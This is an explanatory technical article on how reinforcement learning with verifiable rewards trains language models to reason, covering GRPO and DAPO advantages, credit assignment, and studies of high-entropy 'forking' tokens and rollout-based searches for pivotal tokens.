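# High-entropy forking tokens and the number of real decisions in language-model reinforcement learning

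## How a language model learns to reason from a single reward

Large language models write text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers now improve the models' reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. At most positions in an attempt, a single token holds nearly all of the probability. At a minority of positions, several tokens compete, and researchers often call the tokens there forking tokens. Work since late 2024 reports that these few positions largely determine whether the answer is correct and account for most of what the model learns in training. If so, a response of many thousands of tokens may contain only a handful of choices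 that matter, and the model may have far fewer decisions to learn than the length of the response suggests.

### Tokens, temperature and chains of thought

To produce a token, the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score $z_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

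The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The constant $T$, the sampling temperature, sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose that at $T=1$ the word "so" has a probability of 90% and "but" has 10%, which is odds of 9 to 1. At $T=0.5$ the odds become 81 to 1, and the probability of "so" rises to about 99%. At $T=2$ the odds are only 3 to 1, and it falls to 75%. Because the draw is random, one prompt yields many different responses, and reinforcement learning uses the differences between them. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state. Here the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

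Models do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, because they use the steps already written to generate later tokens. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhang (2026) puts the length of these chains at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models.

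In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions and an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward, so nobody has to write long solutions for the model to copy. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Until then, the reward usually came from a second network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function, which for mathematics can be as simple as comparing the model's answer with the known one.

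The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, meaning a pretrained model that has had no reinforcement learning, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between prescribed tags. DeepSeek did not reward the content of the reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses at temperature 1. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

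### From the reward to an update

Let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $s_t$ be the prompt together with all tokens before position $t$. The success probability

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$$

is the chance that the model ends with a correct answer if it continues from that point. The action value $Q(s_t, x)$ is the same chance once the token $x$ has followed $s_t$. The difference between them, $A(s_t,x) = Q(s_t,x) - V(s_t)$, is the advantage of $x$. If "so" and "but" are equally probable, and 30% of the continuations after "so" succeed against 70% of those after "but", then $V$ is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.2 and +0.2.

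Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction. For a response of $L$ tokens with a reward only at the end, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} A(s_t,x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the change of parameters that makes the token $x_t$ likelier at that point, and the advantage multiplies it. A positive advantage makes the token likelier, a negative one makes it rarer, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone.

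The model does not output $V$ or $Q$ directly, and estimating them at a single position takes many fresh continuations. The REINFORCE algorithm avoids these by using the observed reward of one response in place of $Q$ and subtracting a baseline in place of $V$. The next-token probabilities always sum to one, so adding the same constant to every advantage does not change the average gradient. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled token therefore leaves the gradient correct on average, and a good one reduces its noise. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network called a critic to estimate $V$ at every token.

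*DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic, which is typically about as large as the model itself and hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ responses to the same question and scores each against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

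It then maximizes

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Clipping this ratio removes the gain from moving a token's probability far in one update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the distance between the policy and a fixed reference model.

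If only the first of four responses to a question is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct response therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

| Response | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage, first token | Advantage, 1,000th token | Advantage, last token |
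|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The position $t$ does not appear in the formula for $\hat{A}_i$, so the three right-hand columns cannot differ. An opening phrase in response 1 gets the same multiplier as the step that solved the problem. If response 3 contains 5,000 tokens of correct algebra and then one mistake, both get the same penalty. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that all tokens in a response have the same advantage, and add that the advantages within a group always sum to zero. If all four responses had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

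Many experiments on uncertain tokens use a variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, *DAPO* (2025), which keeps the group-normalized advantage and changes what surrounds it:

$$J_{\mathrm{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\hat{A}_i\big)\Big]$$

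DAPO drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model, on the grounds that long reasoning requires the model to move far from where it began. It also raises the upper clipping range to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. With 0.2 on both sides, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before being clipped, while a token at 0.9 had effectively no limit, and the policy soon lost its variety. DAPO discards any question whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples more questions to fill the batch. It sums over all tokens in the group at once, so each token has the same weight, whereas the factor $1/L_i$ in GRPO gives a token in an 8,000-token response half the weight of a token in a 4,000-token response. A graded penalty discourages responses longer than 16,384 tokens, with a hard stop at 20,480. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the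 2024 AIME from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%, though all tokens in a response still receive the same advantage.

### What equal advantages do to unequal tokens

Equal advantages still do not produce equal updates, because the size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ depends on how certain the model already was. The usual measure of that uncertainty is token entropy,

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\ln p_{t,j},$$

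in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Consider a word that has begun with "denomin". The model gives "ator" a probability of 0.999 and some other ending 0.001. Elsewhere a sentence has just finished, and the model gives "so" and "but" 0.5 each.

$$H_{\text{certain}} = -(0.999\ln 0.999 + 0.001\ln 0.001) \approx 0.008$$

$$H_{\text{split}} = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

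Entropy is a property of the whole distribution at a position, not of the word drawn from it. The model may draw "so" from a high-entropy distribution in one sentence and from one with almost no entropy in the next.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a sampled token pushes on the network's scores with a formula that takes little compute. The squared length of the gradient with respect to those scores is $1 - 2p(x_t) + \sum_j p_j^2$. This is 0.5 for either word at the even split and 0.000002 for "ator". Rewarding the model for a token it was almost certain to write therefore changes almost nothing, whatever the advantage. In the one draw in a thousand that produces the other ending, the value is close to 2. Averaged over draws, the near-certain position contributes about 0.002, so about 250 such positions move the scores as much, in squared length,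 as one even split.

### The credit-assignment problem

Pretraining compares the model's prediction with the actual next token at every position, so every token provides information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which obtains a single number, often indicating only success or failure, after a response that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. To learn well from that number, the training method has to identify which tokens contributed to it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this credit-assignment problem the central open problem of RLVR in *CreditFilter*. Zhang's survey counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026.

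In principle, the solution is to credit each token with its advantage. Since appending a token leads to exactly one new state, this advantage is the change in success probability, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. *OPPO* (2026) notes that these changes telescope, so over a whole response they add up to $R - V(s_1)$, the reward minus the initial success probability. Suppose that response 1 began with a success probability of 0.25, that one token choosing a substitution raised it to 0.85, and that the remaining 1,999 tokens raised it to 1. The ideal credits are 0.60 for the substitution token and 0.15 for the other tokens combined, for a total of 0.75. GRPO, before it divides by the standard deviation, assigns the full 0.75 to each of the 2,000 tokens.

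Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure. "Failure" is a little strong, since by the argument about baselines the shared advantage still gives the right update on average, apart from small distortions from clipping and the group statistics. A filler word appears in both correct and incorrect responses, so the increases and decreases in its probability eventually cancel, but this can take many samples. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into a part due to its own contribution and a part due to all the other tokens. For a phrase with no influence on the answer, the first part is zero, so its whole multiplier of +1.73 or −0.58 is noise.

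This noise grows with the length of the response. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard argument years before RLVR. If the reward correlates only weakly with any single action, the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\cdot\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

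The sum has $L$ uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows almost linearly with the number of steps. Li and colleagues compare this growth to that of a random walk and connect it with a failure they observed, in which models learn well for hundreds of training steps before the gradient suddenly surges and accuracy collapses.

The linear law assumes that steps are similar, but a language model's steps are not. If a near-certain token contributes a 250th of what an even split does, the noise in a response depends much more on its number of uncertain positions than on its number of tokens. The ratio is rough because Li and colleagues' formula measures the push on the scores, which only approximates the change in the parameters. It also doesn't show which of the uncertain tokens earned the reward. Salimans and colleagues distinguished the raw number of steps from an effective number, which a critic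 can reduce at the risk of bias. Whether a chain of thought has a small effective number of steps even without a critic depends on how a fork is defined.

### Two meanings of "forking token"

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) defines a forking token as one that, if replaced with another probable token, would lead the text to a very different outcome. For example, suppose a model is asked who the current British head of state is, and its reasoning begins "The current year is". If the next token is 2021, the answer will be Queen Elizabeth, and if it is 2024, the answer will be King Charles. Finding such tokens requires substituting the alternatives and having the model generate many continuations.

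Half a year later, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, also used the name "forking tokens", but for tokens with high entropy. They set the threshold at 0.672 nats, which the most uncertain 20% of tokens in their sample exceeded, and then trained models with updates from high-entropy tokens alone. The even split between "so" and "but" has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is above the threshold, and a 60–40 split between two candidates is just above it, at 0.673. Calculating entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities as it writes the text.

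A model's uncertainty about a token doesn't always match how much that token affects the answer. The model may be undecided between "so" and "thus", with an entropy of 0.693, and reach the same answer either way. It may also write a digit with a probability of 0.99 when the alternatives would ruin the calculation. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe entropy as a proxy for forking, and observe that the low-compute weighting rules based on such proxies never measure how much changing a token affects the chance of a correct answer.

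From here on, *high-entropy token* means a token at one of the positions where the model is most uncertain, usually the top 20%, as in Wang and colleagues. *Pivotal token* means a token that sharply changes the probability of success, whatever its entropy. This is narrower than the definition used by Bigelow and colleagues, who also count a switch from one wrong answer to another as a fork, but such a switch doesn't change a reward for correctness.

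GRPO treats a 10,000-token response as 10,000 actions, each with its own distribution and all with the same advantage. The decision horizon, which is the number of consequential choices between the prompt and the reward, could be far smaller.

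## High-entropy tokens: where the model is unsure what comes next

One way to estimate the decision horizon is to count the positions where the model is unsure of the next token. Wang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They had it solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME at temperature 1 and computed the entropy at each of the more than one million tokens it wrote. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the positions, so the most likely token at each of those positions had a probability above 99.8%.

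The 0.672 threshold for high-entropy tokens comes from the same sample. It was set so that 20% of the tokens exceed it, so the finding is how low it is. A position where one word has a probability of 85% and ten others have 1.5% each has an entropy of 0.77, which is above the threshold, although the model would write the same word there in most attempts. Four fifths of the tokens are below even this low threshold, but a 10,000-token response still contains about 2,000 high-entropy tokens.

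Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution of entropy to pretraining and to the need for readable text. In older applications of reinforcement learning, such as controlling a robot, the policy often adds the same amount of randomness to every action, so all steps have equal entropy. A pretrained language model has already learned how words end and how sentences usually continue, so it is uncertain mainly where its training text was unpredictable.

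### Which words are uncertain

Wang and colleagues averaged each token's entropy over all its occurrences, left out tokens that occurred 100 times or fewer, and looked at the 100 highest and 100 lowest averages. The highest-entropy tokens include words that connect one piece of reasoning to the next. "Wait", "however" and "unless" mark a shift, "thus" and "also" continue a line of thought, and "since" and "because" give a reason. They also include "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", which introduce assumptions in mathematics. The lowest-entropy tokens are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Most tokens lie between these extremes, partly connecting pieces of reasoning and partly continuing the current one.

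*HTPO* (2026) and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) repeated the analysis and found the same pattern. The second also cautions that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident errors, such as a wrong number to which a model can assign almost all the probability.

These lists rank tokens by average entropy, so they don't establish that most high-entropy tokens are connectives. "Unless" may have a high average but occur only a few hundred times in a million tokens. Digits and variable names may be common enough to account for many of the uncertain positions despite low averages. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) comes closer to a count. It reports that the least uncertain 60% of tokens contribute almost nothing to the total entropy, and that the most frequent words among the top contributors are mainly transition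 words. However, it displays only complete English words, so symbols and fragments are left out.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) kept the fragments, so its high-entropy tokens include "Maybe" and "Wait" but also "frac", "sqrt", "theta" and "alpha", which are pieces of LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas. At these formula positions, the model is choosing between a fraction and a root, or between one variable and another. The two groups also differ in attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text. It is low for "Maybe" and "Wait", where attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens, and high for many formula pieces.

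### The two-temperature test

Wang and colleagues wanted more than word lists to support the name "forking tokens", so they varied the randomness at uncertain and other positions separately. Their decoding rule chooses the temperature anew for each token:

$$T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\text{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672,\\ T_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The subscripts refer to the entropy of the position, so $T_{\text{high}}$ can be a low temperature. The researchers held one temperature at 1, varied the other, and measured the average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Lowering $T_{\text{high}}$ hurt the score much more than lowering $T_{\text{low}}$ did. Raising $T_{\text{high}}$ gave much better results than raising $T_{\text{low}}$, which could make the output nonsensical.

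Part of this follows from arithmetic. If the right token at some position has a probability of 0.999 and a single wrong one has 0.001, a temperature of 2 lowers the odds of choosing the right token from 999:1 to about 32:1, and the chance of an error rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Over 5,000 such positions in a response, the model would make about 150 errors instead of 5. A temperature of 0.5 raises the odds to almost 1,000,000:1, but this changes little because the model hardly ever erred there. At near-certain positions, adding randomness therefore does much more harm than reducing it does good, whether or not the other positions are forks in the reasoning.

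The drop in score from a lower $T_{\text{high}}$ is better evidence, because it does not follow from the arithmetic alone. It shows that the model solves more problems when it keeps some randomness at its uncertain positions. The reason may be that less likely words open useful lines of reasoning, or that a model tends to repeat itself when it always takes the most likely word. Since the rule changes the temperature at all uncertain positions at once, the test cannot determine whether 20 or 2,000 of them are responsible.

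### Training leaves most of the uncertain positions in place

The same researchers also asked whether reinforcement learning changes where a model is uncertain. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps and had the final model write 16 responses to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. They then ran the base model and several intermediate versions over these responses and marked the 20% of positions where each model's entropy was highest.

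The base model and the final model shared 86.67% of their marked positions, whereas two unrelated selections would share about 20%. Overlap with the base model was still 98.70% after 112 steps, stayed near 93% from step 160 to step 800, and was about 87% in later versions. Entropy changed most where it had been high to begin with. It barely changed at near-certain positions, as one would expect from the tiny updates that near-certain tokens produce.

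The overlap is good evidence that pretraining largely determines where a model is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning changes little, because entropy doesn't depend on which word is more likely. For example, reinforcement learning could change the probabilities of "so" and "but" from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%. The more likely word would change, but the entropy would stay the same and the position would remain in the top 20%.

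### Strategy, content and wording

That blindness to the identity of the words matters for counting decisions too. Suppose a model has to find how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40, because in each block of ten only the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 qualify. Here are three positions that might occur in its solution, with invented probabilities:

| Source of uncertainty | Text so far | Next token and its probability | Chance of a correct final answer after each |
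|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | "The easiest way is to" | "count" 0.5, "subtract" 0.3, "list" 0.2 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 |
| Content | "The number that qualify in each block of ten is" | "4" 0.5, "5" 0.3, "3" 0.2 | 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Wording | "There are ten such blocks," | "so" 0.5, "thus" 0.3, "hence" 0.2 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |

All three positions have the same entropy:

$$H = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

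In the first row, the model chooses a method. It can count the last digits that qualify, subtract the number of multiples of 2 or 5 from 100, or list every number and risk making a mistake. In the second row, the method is already chosen, but the answer depends on one digit, and the model will write "5" if it doesn't exclude the numbers ending in 5. In the third row, the sentence ends in "the total is 40" whichever word comes first. All three rows count as forks because their entropy is above the 0.672 threshold, but only the choices in the first two affect the reward.

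These sources of uncertainty overlap in practice. Whether to call an unknown $n$ or $k$ is a choice of content, but it usually matters as little as a choice between synonyms. Writing "wait" instead of "so" looks like a choice of wording, but it may lead the model to go back and check its work.

Some training methods are designed to filter out uninteresting uncertainty. *ARES* (2025), a method for models that process images and text, counts a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% of the batch and it is on a fixed list of reasoning words, such as "but", "however" and "therefore". Digits, answer letters and placeholders do not count. The list makes the count easier to interpret, but it would keep the unimportant "thus" in the third row of the table and discard the decisive "4" in the second.

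### How many high-entropy tokens belong to a plan

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the tokens of a solution into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the rest. More than half of the planning tokens have high entropy, defined here as the top 30%, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens are planning tokens.

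If fewer than a tenth of the top 30% of tokens by entropy are planning tokens, then fewer than 3% of all tokens are both high-entropy and part of a plan. In a 10,000-token response, that is fewer than 300 of the 3,000 high-entropy tokens. The number of separate plans must be smaller still, since one phrase contains several tokens. Treating every high-entropy token as a strategic choice would therefore be wrong more than 90% of the time. Entropy does carry some information about planning, because more than half of planning tokens are in the top 30%, compared with 30% of all tokens.

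How much weight these numbers can bear depends on the labels. Wang, Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid manual annotation, so they identified planning phrases by statistics:

1. They collected all sequences of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. A separate network converted each sequence into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped sequences with similar meanings.
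3. For each group, they counted how many solutions contained at least one of its sequences. They kept the most widespread 20% of groups and labeled every token in a matching phrase as a planning token.

The procedure assumes that strategic language recurs across many different problems, while calculations are specific to one. But phrases such as "complete the square" and "use induction" state a strategy and appear only in the problems they suit, so the procedure can easily miss them. Phrases can also be widespread without being strategic. The researchers' published list includes "we can", "need to" and "which means", as well as single words such as "but", "so" and "now". The procedure as described starts from sequences of at least three words, so it cannot have produced the whole list.

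The list undercounts planning tokens when it misses strategies and overcounts them when it includes common words. As a robustness test, Wang, Xu and colleagues removed a random 30% of the phrases and found that their training curves kept the same shape. The curves therefore do not depend on particular phrases, but the test would not detect systematic gaps in the list. The exact share of planning tokens among high-entropy tokens is therefore uncertain. It is more certain that they are a minority, because the list would have to miss most of the strategic language for them to be a majority.

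Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the other 90% reflect variations in phrasing or calculation that leave the overall plan unchanged, but they did not measure how many. Unlike most variations in phrasing, a variation in calculation can make the model's answer wrong.

### An audit of chain-of-thought entropy

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) split the model's probability distribution by dividing the vocabulary into scaffold (connectives and formatting) and content (everything else). This doesn't require first labeling the words the model wrote. The default scaffold contains 71 connectives, from "wait" and "hmm" to "therefore" and "nevertheless", along with punctuation, line breaks and labels such as "step" and "answer". Mathematical operators count as content.

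Let $s$ be the total probability of all scaffold tokens at a position. The entropy is then exactly the sum of three parts:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

The first part, $H_b(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$, is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token or a content token comes next. Papamichalis and Ruane call it the gate. If the next token is a scaffold token, $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which one it will be, and $H^C$ is the same quantity for content tokens.

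Suppose the model gives "so" and "thus" 0.25 each and the number "12" 0.5. The gate, which is the choice between a connective and content, is an even split and contributes 0.693 nats. The choice between the two connectives contributes $0.5 \times 0.693 \approx 0.347$ nats, and the choice of content contributes nothing because "12" is the only candidate. At another position, the model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "7" 0.4, so all of the 0.673 nats come from content. The first position ranks as the larger fork by total entropy, at 1.04 nats, even though none of its entropy comes from the choice of number.

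Papamichalis and Ruane applied the formula to 13 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH-500. Each run used either reference solutions or solutions the model generated itself. R1-Distill-1.5B, in the table below, is a small model trained to reason by imitating responses from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and text | Gate, share of entropy | Which scaffold token, share | Which content token, share | Top-20% positions where gate and scaffold outweigh content |
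|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reference solutions | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reference solutions | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reference solutions | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, reference solutions | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, own solutions to GSM8K | 20.3% | 17.5% | 62.2% | 34.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, own solutions to MATH-500 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 61.2% | 38.7% |

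The scaffold supplies a larger share of the entropy in models with more training in mathematical reasoning, but content supplies most of it in every row. The tokens that the models wrote are consistent with this. At the most uncertain 20% of positions in its own solutions, R1-Distill-1.5B wrote a connective or a piece of formatting only about a third of the time. The word lists had suggested a larger role for connectives. The choice of measure also affects which positions look like forks. When Papamichalis and Ruane ranked positions by $H^C$ instead of total entropy, only 57% to 59% of this model's top-20% positions stayed in the top 20%.

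These shares depend on the list of scaffold words. Adding 81 function words, such as articles and prepositions, to the list raised the share in the last column from 0.4% to 28.9% for one small base model, Pythia-410M. The three parts also don't correspond to strategy, content and wording. "Content" includes "the" and "we", and a choice between "total" and "sum" counts as content although it is only a matter of wording. A substantial part of the roughly 60% may therefore be interchangeable phrasing, but the audit includes no estimate of how much. The audited models are also all much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that the 0.672 threshold comes from.

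Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether uncertain tokens contain the main content of a solution. They deleted half of the tokens from R1-Distill-1.5B's solutions to GSM8K and asked the model to answer from what was left. It answered 75.5% correctly with the full text, 38.7% with a random half, and 19.9% with the highest-entropy half. Much of this accuracy came from copying, because solutions often state the final answer more than once. After those statements and the last sentence were removed, accuracy was 41.2% with all the remaining text, 40.5% with a randomly chosen unbroken block of half the length, and 12.4% with a random scattering of tokens. Scattered tokens are hard to read, so this is a crude test of importance, but it illustrates that the numbers needed to work out an answer can be ones that the model wrote with near-certainty.

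The last part of the audit concerns routing, which is the influence of a connective on the content after it. If connectives were interchangeable, replacing "so" with "but" would not change the probabilities for the next content token. Papamichalis and Ruane substituted different connectives at the same position, let R1-Distill-1.5B continue to the first content token, and compared the results. The connective carried 0.81 nats of information about that token (interval 0.76 to 0.85), slightly more than the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

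So the connectives in a chain of thought are not all synonyms, and a method that discards them as mere wording would lose some information. But grammar may account for much of the 0.81 nats. The model has to give a reason after "because" and a result after "therefore", so the next word will often differ even if the argument stays the same. The measurement also stops at the first content token, and two continuations that begin differently can still reach the same answer.

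## Pivotal tokens: where the chance of a correct answer changes

Entropy describes only the next token. To find out whether that token affects the answer, researchers cut a response off after it, have the model write $N$ new continuations (rollouts), and use the share that end correctly to estimate the success probability $V$ at that point. The token's measured effect is the difference between the estimates before and after it.

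These estimates are noisy. Each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}},$$

which is about 0.06 for 64 rollouts at $V=0.5$. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so two positions with exactly the same success probability will appear to differ by 0.1 or more about a quarter of the time. A method for finding pivotal tokens therefore needs a rule for how large a change must be and some protection against these accidents. The four best-known methods each use a different rule.

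### Shifts in the distribution of answers

Bigelow and colleagues looked for changes in which answer the model would give, whether or not it was correct. They applied their method, Forking Paths Analysis, to GPT-3.5:

1. The model writes a response, taking the most likely token at each position.
2. At every position, the researchers substitute each of the ten most likely tokens that has a probability of at least 5%.
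3. After each substitute, the model writes 30 continuations, and a second model extracts their final answers.
4. The researchers combine these answers into an outcome distribution for the position, giving more weight to the more probable tokens.

They then measured how far each outcome distribution was from the one at the start of the response and fitted a change-point model, which splits this series of distances into straight segments with jumps between them. They concluded that a response contained a change point if the series was nine times as likely to have at least one jump as to have none. A single noisy estimate rarely leads to that conclusion, because the estimates after it return to their old level.

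| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Responses with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track a coin and answer yes or no | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many fields | 43% | 0.13 |
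| HotpotQA | Questions that require several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In six of the seven tasks, most responses had no change point, and the model usually favored one answer from start to finish. The samples were small, about 30 questions for most tasks, because analyzing one response took about a million tokens.

One HotpotQA question required the name of an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other forks were harder to predict. In a GSM8K problem, the most likely answer was \$3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and \$504 if it wrote "by". The correct answer was 21, so this token would not count as pivotal because both answers are wrong.

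The last column of the table comes from a survival analysis, which covers the tokens that the model could have written but did not. The hazard $h_t$ at a position is the total probability of alternatives that would shift the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. With two possible answers, that is a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8. Survival is the chance of drawing no such token in the whole response:

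$$S = \prod_t (1-h_t)$$

Bigelow and colleagues presumably computed this standard form, because the formula printed in the paper would give values close to 1.

The coin-flip task shows why the two measures differ. None of its responses had a change point, but average survival was only 0.20. Eighty positions with a 2% hazard each would be enough to produce that value. A response can therefore have no change point because the model kept choosing safe tokens, even though random sampling would probably have picked an unsafe one somewhere.

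### The point of no return

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied only wrong responses. They ran 64 rollouts after every token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no rollout is correct and the share of correct rollouts stays below 5% at every later token. In one example, the model wrote "owed" where "paid" would have led to many more correct answers.

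They found a critical token in all 100 wrong responses to MATH problems and in 99 of the 100 to GSM8K problems. High counts are to be expected, because a response that ends with a wrong answer has a success probability of zero at the end and so must reach zero somewhere. The rule also sets no minimum for the drop, so it would select a token that lowers the success probability from 3% to 0% even if an earlier token had lowered it from 70% to 3%.

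The replacement test provides better evidence of an effect. Lin and colleagues banned the critical token at its position and let the model continue with another one. The model then answered correctly about 30% of the time, compared with 0% when it kept the token. For over 90% of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was correct, but a 4% chance of success per attempt is enough to make that likely.

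In 65% of the GSM8K responses and 87% of the MATH responses, the critical token was not the error that human annotators had marked. In MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. A response can be bound to end in a wrong answer before it contains anything false, and a response that already contains an error can still reach the right answer. The critical tokens also differ from the connectives at the top of the entropy lists. Of the 100 critical tokens in each dataset, 45 in GSM8K and 56 in MATH were numbers or mathematical operators, while 18 and 23 were function words.

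*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses the term "critical tokens", here for tokens in correct responses. A token is critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer when the model continues with its most likely token at each step. This rule measures the effect of choosing a different token, but not how likely the model is to choose it. It can therefore select tokens that strongly affect the answer even where the model has little uncertainty about which token to choose.

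### Searching by halves

Microsoft's researchers wanted to find both helpful and harmful tokens and to avoid running rollouts at every position. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe their solution, Pivotal Token Search:

1. Estimate the success probability at the beginning and end of a response.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.2, stop.
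3. Otherwise, split the response in half and repeat the comparison for each half.
4. Continue until every remaining segment is a single token, and keep the tokens that change the success probability by at least the threshold.

If a 1,000-token response contains one large change and is otherwise flat, the search finds it with about a dozen estimates instead of 1,000.

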